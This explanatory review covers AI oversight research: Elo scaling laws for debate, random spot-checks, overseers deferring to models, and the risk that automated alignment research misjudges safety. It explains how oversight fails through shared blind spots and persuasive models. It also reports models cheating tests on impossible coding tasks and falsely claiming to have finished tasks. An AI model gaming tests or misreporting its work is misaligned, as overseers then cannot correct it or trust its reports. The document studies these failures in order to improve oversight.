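Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as the overseen system pulls ahead. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer's rating in an oversight game is *G* and the other side's is *H*, then:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*H* − *G*)/400</sup>)

The overseer wins half the time if the ratings are equal, and about 9% of the time if its rating is 400 points lower. In the debate game, the judge tried to identify the correct side. More capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were hardly better at defeating a judge, so oversight worked better in debate than in the other three games tested. But on one of the four question sets, more capable judges were little better than weaker ones.

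Developers might also oversee in steps, with each model supervising a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Every step has to succeed, so Engels and colleagues calculate the overall chance of success by multiplying the chances for each step. When the final system was 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, debate had a 51.7% chance of success with the best number of steps, and the chance was lower for stronger systems.

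Multiplying the success rates of each step in a chain of overseers assumes that the steps fail independently. Under that assumption, five steps that each succeed 90% of the time would all succeed 59% of the time. If one blind spot caused all the failures, they would coincide, and the chain would succeed 90% of the time. Shared errors therefore make this formula underestimate reliability, although they have the opposite effect on the formula for repeated checks of one answer. But if every overseer has the same blind spot, no later overseer can notice that an earlier one failed because of it.

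### Checking one part at a time

An overseer that cannot judge a whole argument may be able to judge small pieces of it. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) shows that this works if each check has a known chance of exposing an error.

Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule meets 100 requirements. If the schedule breaks ten of them, checking one requirement at random exposes the problem 10% of the time, and 29 random checks miss it less than 5% of the time. This holds however persuasive the model is, because chance decides what the overseer looks at. If the schedule breaks only one requirement, getting the chance of a miss below 5% takes 299 random checks, so it would be quicker to go through all 100. Random checking saves work only when an error shows up in many places. Some mathematical tests make even a single error show up this way.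 For example, a simple randomised test catches a wrong product of two matrices at least half the time, wherever the error is.

False rejections add up here too, because an overseer that gets each check right 98% of the time gets 20 in a row right only 67% of the time.

According to Zhang and colleagues, a model can do the checking only if its chance of passing a false claim has a known upper limit that holds for every argument. Average accuracy does not provide that limit. If the model misreads a requirement in the same way as the generator, choosing requirements at random will not help, because the model will pass that requirement whenever it is chosen. Breaking the task into parts will also leave the shared error in one of them.

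People also find it difficult to judge an argument's steps separately. In experiments that William Saunders and colleagues described in 2020, each judge saw one step of an argument. Judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

### Overseers who defer

An oversight scheme can produce good results even if the overseer never catches an error on a hard question. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses an earlier success and concludes that people probably answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

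Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions, and the model is right 80% of the time on any group of them. If the person defers to the model on the other 60, they get 88 right, which is better than either would do alone. But they also accept all 12 of the model's errors on those 60 questions. If the questions get harder and the person knows only five answers, the total falls to 81. If those five are easy questions that the model also gets right, the total is only 80, the same as the model's own score.

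In the main experiment, participants became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Neither of the two simple schemes that Recchia and colleagues tested had an overall advantage, though they caution that this is weak evidence about more elaborate schemes.

Overseers tend to defer more to more capable models. *Confirmation bias* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, describes an experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger models that argued for an assigned answer, and so became less accurate. The judges in Elasky and colleagues' last two pairings similarly summarised the critic's claims instead of checking them. To detect such deference, researchers can compare an oversight scheme with one that accepts every answer, and separately score the questions that the overseer could not have answered alone.

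### When AI does the safety research

The most consequential work for an AI overseer may be judging whether the next AI system is safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that such judgments could be badly wrong even if no model sabotages the research. The authors work at the UK's AI Security Institute. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and several proposals would have AI agents do a growing share of it. The argument runs as follows:

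1. The research has to produce an overall safety assessment, meaning an estimate of the chance that the next system is secretly pursuing its own goals. Deploying the system is justified only if the estimate is low and accurate.
2. Making that estimate involves judgments that have no clear test of success and on which people are systematically unreliable. Researchers cannot safely put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm and see what happens, so they have to decide what indirect evidence implies. They also have to combine many studies whose errors may be related.
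3. Errors in research by AI will probably be harder to spot than errors in human research. Training rewards work that looks right to people, so the remaining errors are those that people miss. Agents may also make mistakes unlike human ones, rely on arguments people cannot follow, and produce more papers than people can read carefully. Finally, agents with the same weights and training data may repeat one another's mistakes.
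4. Other sciences correct their errors by trying again. Here, the first sign of an error could be the deployment of a dangerous system.
5. Agents therefore have to make these judgments reliably the first time, and no existing training method ensures that. Developers can train agents on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over, or use scalable oversight, which has no good way yet to combine related evidence.

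Studies that clear a system can be much weaker evidence of its safety when they share an assumption. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new system is unsafe, and each of ten studies would clear an unsafe system half the time and a safe one always. If the studies err independently and all ten clear the system, the chance that it is unsafe falls to about 1 in 4,000. If all ten depend on the same assumption, and so clear an unsafe system together or not at all, the chance falls only to 11%. An overall assessment that treated these dependent studies as independent would be wrong even if every study reported its own result and uncertainty correctly.

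AI labs have already reported models misrepresenting their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI's that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished a task in 29% of samples. Reviewers currently catch many such dishonest failures fairly easily, but a grader that reads only the agent's account might accept it.

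### Objections to the argument

Bowkis and colleagues accept that human researchers share assumptions too and that science has progressed anyway. Their example is that physicists believed for decades that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. Their case depends on whether alignment researchers can correct such errors in time. Researchers can do so to some extent, because they can study weaker systems whose failures do little damage, and the proposals the paper discusses keep each new system only slightly more capable than the last. But Bowkis and colleagues doubt that methods tested this way will keep working on systems more capable than people, where reviewers can no longer judge the results.

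The claim that errors are more closely related in AI research than in human research is plausible but unmeasured. In Kohli's experiments, models' errors were much more strongly correlated than people's, but the task was to judge pairs of sentences. Agents from several developers, using different methods, might share fewer errors than a single human research group does. Bowkis and colleagues do not compare the two. They explain how an assessment could fail but do not estimate how likely that is.

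Reviewers could also ask for a few decisive studies instead of thousands. The evidence would be easier to combine, but if an agent chooses the studies, the assessment depends on its judgment of which ones matter. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents run a few new studies designed to capture what the larger body of work found, then having a separate agent try to predict the original conclusions from them. An agent that shares the misconceptions behind those conclusions might predict them well even where they are false, so the method would also need some conclusions that people have confirmed independently.

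Debate and critique have improved since the early trials, but mainly on problems with definite answers. Kenton and colleagues warn that on problems without definite answers, a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasive reasoning. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing this on research completed after a model's training data ends, so the outcome is known but the model has not seen it. They also suggest having one team hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with help from AI agents, tries to find them.
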